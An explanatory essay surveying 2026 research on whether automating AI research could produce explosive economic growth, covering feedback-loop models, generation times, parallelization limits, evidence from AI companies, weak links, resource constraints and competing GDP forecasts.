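Software is only one source of AI labour. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research on software, chips and technology in general. Better software and better chips both provide more AI labour, which can then speed up all three kinds of research. This technological feedback loop operates alongside an economic one, in which research raises output and higher output pays for more research.

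Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%, and machines do a share b of chip research. Research effort on chips then rises by about b%. If λ is 1, this extra effort can make chips b/β% better before new ideas become so hard to find that progress returns to its old pace. Better chips are equivalent to more AI labour, so the original 1% has produced a further b/β%. If the further gains from all kinds of research add up to more than 1%, the loop feeds itself. For software and chips, the condition is

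b(software)/β(software) + b(chips)/β(chips) > 1

Suppose β is 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. The chip and economy figures match Bloom and colleagues' measurements, and the software figure makes λ/β equal to 1, within the range Chan and colleagues cite. In the table, the feedback is the percentage by which a 1% rise in AI labour would raise AI labour again if machines did all the work listed. Dividing 1 by the feedback gives the share of tasks machines must do to reach the threshold between ordinary and explosive growth.

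| Where machines do the work | Feedback if fully automated | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.5 | 13% |

The last row includes the economic loop and gives capital a weight of one third in production. Better technology and machine labour both raise output, and people spend part of the extra output on more chips.

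Even full automation of software research only just reaches the line. Chips need far less automation because their β is so low.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years when machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. With the values of β above, software would contribute 1 to the total, chips 0.25 and the rest of the economy about 0.07. The total is 1.32. Software alone reaches the threshold of 1, and chips contribute most of the remaining 0.32.

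The total depends on β for software, which is uncertain. If it were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity. At the low end of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, where λ/β is 0.73, the total would be 1.05. Growth would still be explosive, but only because of the chips, and the singularity would be much further away because the total would barely exceed 1.

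The simulation also doesn't show when machines will be able to do all software research, the point at which its six years begin, and it assumes that trends will continue far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push λ/β below 1. Tasks that machines can't do could also slow the loop, although Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds if automation advances fast enough.

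### The time it takes to go around the loop

These equations assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new model or manufacture a new chip before anyone can use it. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one loop the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

In Roodman's example, an economy that reinvests once a generation never reaches infinity for the same reason. If each step takes at least some minimum time, there can be no singularity, however large the steps get.

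So the generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If they do, each generation only has to add the same amount as the last.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take just under four years. After that, speed doubles every month, so there is no singularity, but computers still become about 4,000 times faster each year.

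Li and colleagues find something similar when they add a fixed delay between an improvement and its use by AI researchers. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, any fixed delay removes the singularity. If the delay is three months, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so ten doublings become 20 and then 40. This result depends on the delay affecting all AI labour, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help immediately.

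Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Efficiency first grows exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, efficiency levels off as the technology approaches some limit, which could be the best possible algorithm for a given chip or a lack of training data.

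Ord puts the generation time of research at seconds for redesigning the software around a model, months for improving how a company trains one, and decades for replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips. This is a problem for the six-year simulation, because the research with the strongest feedback is also among the slowest. A better way of designing chips for existing factories could help sooner, but the historical β for chips also reflects progress in manufacturing. So the conclusion that growth would be explosive is more secure than its timing.

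Generation times are a good reason to reject a literal singularity, which few researchers expected, but a weaker reason to doubt a large acceleration. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, a decade of progress would take a year.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Automation could also produce more AI researchers than anyone can use. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) bases his argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* on the difference between making goods and making ideas. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team might write the same paper as the first, which would add almost nothing of value.

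Standard models allow for some duplication by setting λ below 1, but they still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would help, since engineers could test many changes at once.

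Trammell calls tools for dividing and combining researchers' work "parallelization technology". One example is software from Anthropic that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, useful research effort is limited by either the number of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer.

The result depends on how quickly this technology improves. Suppose the limit is already binding, and each 1% gain in AI efficiency raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once by some percentage. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, Trammell's three cases are as follows.

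| Rise in the limit for each 1% gain in efficiency | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | The limit makes no difference, and the singularity comes after about 17 months |
| 0.8% | Growth still explodes, but the singularity comes after almost five years |
| 0.72% | Growth is exponential and never accelerates |

The 17-month figure is slightly lower than the 19 months in the earlier table because it assumes continuous growth. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of parallelization technology, so the historical record is a poor guide to what happens when researchers are plentiful. Past data can still count against an explosion if software efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, but faster growth is no longer enough to predict one.

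AI research is hard to split into parts that can be done at the same time, for at least two reasons. Training a model involves long chains of calculations in which each step depends on the result of the one before, and more chips don't shorten the chain. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems should be better at this than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and share its records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI takes over the research.

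Copies of the same AI would also make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. In the long run, he expects AI systems to vary more in how they think than people do, because developers can alter them much more freely. AI researchers could also get better at choosing which experiments to run, which would speed up research without adding more researchers. Either change would make the limit less severe than the simple equation implies.

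He proposes measuring it by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time and seeing at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work. Researchers could then test how far better coordination tools raise that size.

### How early could an observer tell?

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, either at a constant average rate or at a rate that rises after each one. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and how much it would rise, and must decide which process is at work with at most a 5% chance of error, whichever it is.

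The answer depends heavily on how large each improvement is. The table gives average times based on Chan and colleagues' estimates of λ and β.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements observed | Time before the observer can tell | Time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
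| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer gets the evidence with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but only near the end if it comes in a few leaps. Large leaps also make the date of the singularity much harder to predict. In the model, 90% of singularities occur between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start when each improvement is 1%, but between 9.7 and 31.9 months when each is a doubling.

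A real observer would probably need longer. People outside AI companies see occasional model releases instead of every improvement, and they don't know the starting rate or the size of the acceleration. Ord's more basic point is that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth leads to a singularity, because that also depends on how the process behaves afterwards. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop is getting faster.

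Companies could also weaken the loop by diverting some AI labour to other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues find that diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. For growth to be exponential instead, the share would have to rise with efficiency, reaching 47% when efficiency is ten times its starting level and 85% at a thousand times.

### Signs of a speed-up at AI companies

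Companies don't publish the quantities in these equations, so researchers have looked for other signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The most direct evidence comes from workers' own reports. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and about twofold in its own survey, and says that both sources urge caution. Anthropic's staff also added eight times as many lines of code to its software as before. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' productivity. But METR warns that lines of code are hard to translate into research progress.

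AI looked less impressive in a test with a measurable result. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors put in about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve the record. The models were better value than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, and the best one achieved a gain of about 1.5%. The $2,500 estimate is very uncertain, though, and companies have since released much stronger models.

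The evidence from Anthropic as a whole is stronger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, summarises an investigation in which METR had unusual access to the company. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The published report leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

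A doubling of the pace isn't proof of an explosive loop, because the pace has nearly doubled before for another reason. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies began to develop models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a different test, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

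OpenAI's data point to a sharper change. In November 2026, the company published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. The loss fell much faster in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

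The change looks sharper because a slow period came before it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely fell in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI made most of its progress then through later stages of training. He also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Even if the curve is accurate, OpenAI credits the drop mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal.

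In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI improving more slowly at real work than benchmark-based forecasts predict. This would matter for the loop, because AI research is real work with unclear goals, while benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark.

More computing power would speed up AI progress even without any feedback. In the equation for efficiency, buying more chips raises C, which the simplest version of the loop holds constant. A rising C makes progress faster whether λ is above or below β, so we can't tell from faster progress alone which is larger.

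Together, the measurements make it likely that AI is already speeding up AI research, perhaps enough to account for much of a doubling at Anthropic. They don't show that the loop can sustain itself. If λ/β is below 1, AI could double the pace of research as it took over more tasks, but the pace would then fall back once no tasks were left to automate, unless computing power kept growing.

### From faster AI to faster GDP growth

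A rise in AI efficiency affects GDP only if AI does work that people pay for outside AI research. Suppose machines do 5% of the tasks in production, as in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, and capital has a weight of one third, so that AI labour has a weight of about 0.033 in output. If λ/β is 1.39, efficiency rises 512-fold in 17 months, and output rises by a factor of 512^0.033, or about 23%. That is roughly 16% a year, which is several times today's growth rate but far slower than the growth in AI labour.

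Even this is probably too generous. AI computing capacity doubles about every ten months according to Trammell and Korinek, so it grows about 2.3-fold a year. If AI already did 5% of production tasks, the same formula would imply that this growth alone raised output by about 2.8% a year, which is most of the world economy's growth. Either AI does much less than 5% of the work, or additional AI labour is worth less than the formula assumes because other tasks limit what it can add.

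AI might also remain unable to do many jobs even if its software becomes more efficient. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not help AI learn tasks when nobody has a clear way to score the results. AI companies could then have enormous numbers of virtual programmers without having an AI that could run a care home.

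GDP growth could also accelerate without an explosion in software. In the models, once machines do all the work in production, investment alone can multiply them, however hard it becomes to improve AI. This would require building factories, robots and power stations, so it would appear in investment statistics well before it had much effect on GDP. A software explosion could start with almost no sign in GDP, because it needs only the chips AI companies already have.

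## How far can slow tasks and scarce resources hold growth back?

Even very fast progress in AI would raise GDP only modestly if people still did most other work at their usual pace. Jones's essay "A.I. and Our Economic Future" focuses on this problem. He uses the term "weak links" for tasks that improve slowly and limit total output. For example, computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

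The idea goes back to the "O-ring" theory, which Michael Kremer published in 1993, the same year as his population model. As Conversable Economist explains, O-rings were the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 they turned brittle in the cold and leaked, and the shuttle exploded, so one cheap part destroyed the value of all the others.

Jones points out that weak links slow AI's benefits but could speed up its harms. Making an economy much richer requires improving almost every link, but breaking one can do great damage. His example is someone who uses an AI system skilled at software to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

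### What would unlimited software be worth?

A short calculation gives the value of doing some tasks infinitely well. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI makes unlimited and Z the output of everything else. Jones and Tonetti combine them in a formula equivalent to

Y^(−r) = a·X^(−r) + b·Z^(−r), where r = (1−σ)/σ

Here a and b measure how important each group is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, r is positive and both groups are essential.

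In a competitive market, the X tasks earn a share s of all income, equal to the first term's share of the total. The second term is therefore (1−s)·Y^(−r). As X grows without limit, X^(−r) shrinks to zero and only the second term is left:

new Y^(−r) = (1−s)·Y^(−r)

Raising both sides to the power −1/r gives

new Y / Y = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Income share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
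|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by 8% if it is 0.8. For tasks that earn half of all income, the same change would double output if σ is 0.5 and raise it 16-fold if σ is 0.8. If σ is 1, the gain would be infinite for any group of tasks, however small their share of income.

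Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, worth half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives the same result when σ is 0.2.

The formula leaves out an important gain because it holds the output of the other tasks fixed, in effect assuming that the office workers AI replaces stop working. Suppose instead that all the people and equipment AI replaces could do the remaining tasks as well as those already doing them. If they had earned half of all income, the output of those tasks would double, and total output would rise to 2.4 times its original level, instead of by 19%. Programmers can't all become good electricians or nurses, so the real gain would probably lie somewhere in between.

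### Why fast-improving industries shrink

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why rapid progress in one industry may do little for the economy as a whole. As Jones (2025) puts it in a set of slides, growth depends less on what people do well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

Baumol's effect works through prices. When σ is 0.5 and the relative price of a good falls by 1%, people buy only about 0.5% more of it, so they spend less on it. Suppose two industries each receive half of all spending, and productivity grows 10% a year in one and 1% a year in the other. Overall productivity growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at 5.5% a year. After about 50 years, the fast industry's relative price has fallen to a hundredth of what it was, and its share of spending has dropped to 9%. Overall productivity then grows only 1.8% a year,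 although neither industry has slowed down.

Computers seem to fit this pattern. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, but its price fell faster.

The income share of machines also depends on how many tasks they do. It falls as machines improve at the tasks they already do and rises as they take on new ones. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation*, where σ is below 1, machines take over new tasks fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, so capital's share of income rises. Capital's share of American business income also rose in Jones and Tonetti's data, from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023. So Baumol's effect holds growth back only to the extent that machines fail to spread to new tasks.

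The people who do the remaining tasks can gain from this. In slides from May 2026, Jones recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because their job involves much more than reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does the whole job.

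### How much growth has automation produced?

Jones and Tonetti use the weak-link model to measure past automation. In the model, people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once these are cheaper. At the moment of switching, both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. This gives

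TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks plus any other source of productivity growth. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is estimated at −0.1% a year, the capital share at 0.35 and the gap between machines and people at 3.6 percentage points. These estimates imply TFP growth of about 1.2% a year, nearly all of it from better machines.

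To estimate the gap, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which official statistics don't record. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do, then to estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. The averages suggest that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

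Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Because of Baumol's effect, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. They did the same calculation for individual industries, assuming that automation stopped in 1987, and found that at least 20% of TFP growth would have disappeared in computers, 50% in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles.

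The 87% figure is much less certain than it looks. It assumes a σ of 0.3. With σ at 0.1 it falls to 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it rises to 134%, which would mean that productivity fell. The result depends even more on Deep Research's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the minimum loss of growth is close to zero. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency.

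The main result has also changed between drafts. In a February talk, summarised by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. Research depends on the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so weak links slow it down too. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find (β = 3).

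Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. In one, machines improve as they have in American private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. The 29 March 2026 version of their paper gives these results for the case where machines eventually do every task.

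| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | little changed | nearly 10% |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite |
| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | no value |

Even the fast scenario takes about 40 years to reach infinity. It also starts in 2020 with growth at more than twice the long-run American rate, so it assumes machines had already been improving much faster than they really were.

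Jones and Tonetti also model a case in which people always have to do 3% of tasks. Growth then eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. But in the slow scenario, this case is indistinguishable from full automation for about 75 years. Whether some tasks will always need a person therefore matters much less for growth this century than how quickly machines take over the rest.

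There is also an intermediate case, in which the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With the slow scenario's settings, growth then rises towards 19% a year, but extremely slowly. That final rate depends on Φ, the strength of the feedback from output through research and back to output. The formula is

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 and assume population growth of 1%. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and if it were above 1, growth would explode. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell which of these cases is right, but growth over the next few decades would be similar in all of them.

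The results have shifted with each revision. In the slow scenario, Jones and Tonetti put output in 2060 at 19% above trend in January and 13% in March. Jones's slides from May show growth in the fast scenario reaching 13%. In July, Peter McCluskey described a newer version on his blog Bayesian Investor, with σ at 0.2 and 13% growth by 2040 in the fast scenario. A lower σ on its own would slow the acceleration, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other settings.

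### Could automation go much faster?

McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that seem likely to need people for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

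We can use the model to work out how fast automation would have to be. If capital's share of income is steady and other sources of productivity growth have faded away,

growth of income per person = improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)

If people improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, machines must take over about 7% of the remaining tasks each year for growth to reach 10%. Growth of 30% requires about 21%, roughly twelve times the historical pace. At that rate, the share of tasks that people do would halve every three to four years. Lowering σ to 0.2 raises the rate needed for 30% growth only to about 24%. In this range, the pace of automation matters far more than the exact value of σ, which supports McCluskey's decision to focus on that pace.

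His evidence for such a fast pace is mixed. He is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, contain little of the recent progress in AI. But his main evidence is METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and these cover work on computers. He cites research on robot dexterity to argue that the trend will extend to physical work, and he argues that the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones's slides give a reason for caution. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than 20 years later they are still spreading.

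In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that a growth economist would have recognised all the model's parts ten years ago. Coey also objects that the model has research improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. These weak links are scarce and therefore expensive, so removing one is very profitable. This is a good point, but companies had the same incentive throughout the period when automation advanced by under 2% a year. The incentive would lead to faster automation only if AI also made the difficult tasks easier to automate.

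Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. They would make a large difference if they could do the tasks that people still do, but very little if they did more of what machines already do well. Coey further suggests that people and machines may share the slow tasks instead of one replacing the other, so better machines would also make people more productive. In that case, Jones and Tonetti's assumption that people improve by only 0.5% a year, which they say they chose partly by introspection, might be too low.

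Coey adds that AI could change the idea production function itself. It might help scientists combine earlier work, which would lower β, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. He gives no estimates and admits that proposing such changes is far easier than modeling them.

Davidson and colleagues proved that growth can still explode when σ is below 1, provided automation advances fast enough. In the equation above, if the automation rate keeps rising, growth keeps rising too. Every task remains essential, but people have fewer left to do and can put more work into each. Weak links therefore don't make an explosion impossible, but the proof gives no reason to expect automation to be that fast.

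### Is σ really below 1?

Most of the evidence comes from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that finds an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent studies that put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ because when machines get cheaper, firms also give them new tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. These estimates are a good reason to think σ was below 1 during the period the studies cover.

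The falling income share of computers is weaker evidence. We would expect a fall if σ were below 1, but the share rose for several years before it fell, and it also depends on how many tasks firms give to computers.

The model also assumes that the list of tasks never changes. Inventions only give people new ways to do the same task, as when farmers went from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a satellite-guided tractor. In practice people can sometimes drop a task, as farmers do when they sow without tilling. Jones and Tonetti considered letting people invent new goods that need new tasks, and expected similar results from a much more complicated model. But if people can redesign production to avoid its slowest steps, weak links hold growth back less over decades than they appear to in any single year.

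Estimates of σ are a poor guide to an economy in which machines can do any task. The weak-link formula assumes that one group of tasks stays fixed while another expands. If machines can do everything, people can build twice as many of them and do twice as much of every task, so output doubles whatever σ is. A bicycle workshop with twice as many frames and wheels makes twice as many bicycles, even though neither part can replace the other. McCluskey is therefore right that σ between tasks stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, provided people can also double the other inputs to production.

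That condition could fail in two ways. First, people may insist that humans provide some services, such as live music or sport, and may spend a growing share of their income on those services as everything else gets cheaper. Second, production needs some inputs that machines can't make.

### Land, energy and materials

AI will not create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist notes. Whether this stops fast growth depends on what is scarce. A fixed quantity of land limits how large output can get, while a limit on how many power stations people can build each year limits how fast output can grow but not its eventual size.

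The weak-link formula also gives a ceiling for output when resources are fixed. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5% of income, so machines could multiply inputs worth about 95% of income. Here σ measures how easily other inputs can replace resources, and its value may be quite different from the value between tasks. If nobody learned to use resources more efficiently, output could rise at most about twofold with σ at 0.2, 20-fold with σ at 0.5 and 160,000-fold with σ at 0.8 (last row of the table).

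Output can grow very fast for years before it nears a ceiling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the inputs that machines can supply grow by 30% a year. Output grows by 28% in the first year, 13% in the twelfth and 2% in the twenty-first. By then it is about 18 times its original size, close to the 20-fold ceiling, and the owners of land and other resources receive more than 90% of all income, up from 5% at the start. An input with a small share of income today can therefore become important later, because Baumol's effect makes whatever remains scarce more valuable.

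The ceiling rises if people learn to get more from the same resources. If they use resources 2% more efficiently each year, output can keep growing at 2% a year after it reaches the ceiling. Resources then limit the long-run growth rate, much as slowly improving people do in Jones and Tonetti's model.

The history of American farmland gives some reason to doubt that the σ for land is very low. In Hansen and Prescott's figures, farmland lost about nine-tenths of its value relative to GDP between 1870 and 1990, as farmers got more from each acre and most production moved to factories. If σ were very low, the fixed supply of land should have earned a growing share of income as other inputs multiplied. Other resources may not follow the same path, but farmland shows that an essential input can become less important as an economy grows.

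Energy is different from land because people can produce much more of it. Sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at several thousand times the rate at which people use energy. Suppose the economy could eventually use 1,000 times as much energy as it does now. If energy efficiency didn't improve, an economy growing by 3% a year would take more than 230 years to reach that limit, and one growing by 30% a year would take 26 years. Total energy supply could therefore support a few decades of explosive growth.

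The speed of construction is the more immediate problem. If energy supply can grow by at most 10% a year and the economy uses energy 3% more efficiently each year, output can't grow much faster than 13% a year for long. It could for a while, because energy is a small part of total costs, but energy would become steadily more expensive until it held back everything else. McCluskey expects limits of this kind to replace human labour as the main constraint after 2030. Robots could build power stations faster than people do, but they would still need sites, permits and grid connections. Conversable Economist also counts slow organisational and political change among the weak links.

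Materials limit output less directly. People can recycle metals, and a product's value doesn't depend on its weight. Desktop computers have vastly more transistors than they did in the 1970s without using vastly more silicon. But making more machines still takes physical parts, and if production uses up a resource faster than people can replace it or find substitutes, output can fall, as it does in Roodman's simulation of collapse.

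### Experiments that can't be hurried

Physical experiments can hold research back even if AI makes thinking almost free. Jones and Tonetti note that Benjamin Jones has used the same kind of cost shares to study weak links in research. If experiments make up half of research costs and AI supplies unlimited amounts of everything else, effective research effort in the formula doubles when σ is 0.5 and rises 16-fold when σ is 0.8.

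A one-time increase in research effort would not permanently raise technology's growth rate if ideas keep getting harder to find. With β at 3 and λ at 1, doubling research effort would eventually make technology 26% better than it would otherwise have been, and a 16-fold increase would make it 2.5 times as good.

Robots might also build and run more laboratories, which would remove the limit on the number of experiments, but they could not always make each experiment shorter. Conversable Economist expresses the hope that AI research will give people several more decades of healthy life, but testing whether a treatment prevents disease ten years later takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

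Waiting for experiments slows growth without setting a ceiling on knowledge, and the size of the slowdown depends on how much people learn from each round. Suppose each round takes ten years and must end before the next begins. If each round doubles productivity, growth averages about 7% a year. If AI can plan and interpret so many experiments at once that each round raises productivity tenfold, growth averages about 26% a year, even though each experiment still takes just as long.

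## What do forecasts and the data of 2026 show?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, published by AI Frontiers, contrasts this with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which GDP grows 18% a year. Official forecasters are near the low end. According to *AI's phony war?*, published by Faster, Please!, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve expect American growth below 2% for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs expects just over 2%.

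Ben Moll and Alex Imas take a middle position in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), where they suggest growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), prepared for Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues describe three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10–15% growth, but e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko* quotes him as adding that there is no scientific way to calculate such numbers.

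The highest figure comes from GATE, an Epoch AI simulation explained in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader question about the world at the end of 2030, and about 80% of each group it surveyed expected it to look much like the world of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

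| Forecast | Where and when | Growth a year | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | US, ten years | AI adds about 0.07 points | Few tasks are worth automating |
| Moll and Imas | Rich countries, 10–15 years | 4–5%; above 10% "extremely unlikely" | Automation spreads slowly and spending shifts to what people still do |
| Anthropic, modest | US, 2030 | 2.4% | People use AI for 4% of tasks |
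| Anthropic, substantial | US, 2030 | 5.4% | People use AI for 12% of tasks |
| Anthropic, extreme | US, 2030 | 15.4% | People use AI for 30% of tasks |
| Amodei | Rich countries, no date | 10–15% | No model |
| GATE, default | World, 2027 | 23% | Investors put a quarter of world output into AI |
| GATE, with obstacles | World, when AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% | Investors hold back and workers can't change tasks |
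| Forecasting Research Institute | World, end of 2030 | No figure | Adoption is uneven and productivity gains come late |

### Four numbers behind most of the gap

Acemoglu and Anthropic's economists use much the same arithmetic. Both start with the share of tasks AI can do, then ask how often people will use it for those tasks and how much they will save each time. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu put these at about 20%, 23% and 27%. The table compares his figures with those in the Anthropic scenarios, whose productivity gains are converted into cost savings.

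| | Tasks AI can do | How often people use it for them | Saving each time | Rise in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, after ten years | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Modest, by 2030 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Substantial, by 2030 | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% |
| Extreme, by 2030 | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% |

Multiplying the first three columns by each other and by labour's share of income (just under 60%) gives a result close to the last column, though it falls short when the savings are large. The modest scenario nearly matches Acemoglu's estimate, but takes a few years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, each of the first three numbers is two to three times as large as Acemoglu's, and together they make the gain almost 20 times as large.

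GDP rises more than TFP because people also build more machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI, and GDP is 32% larger. If a given rise in the return on capital produced only a third as much additional capital, GDP would be 21% larger.

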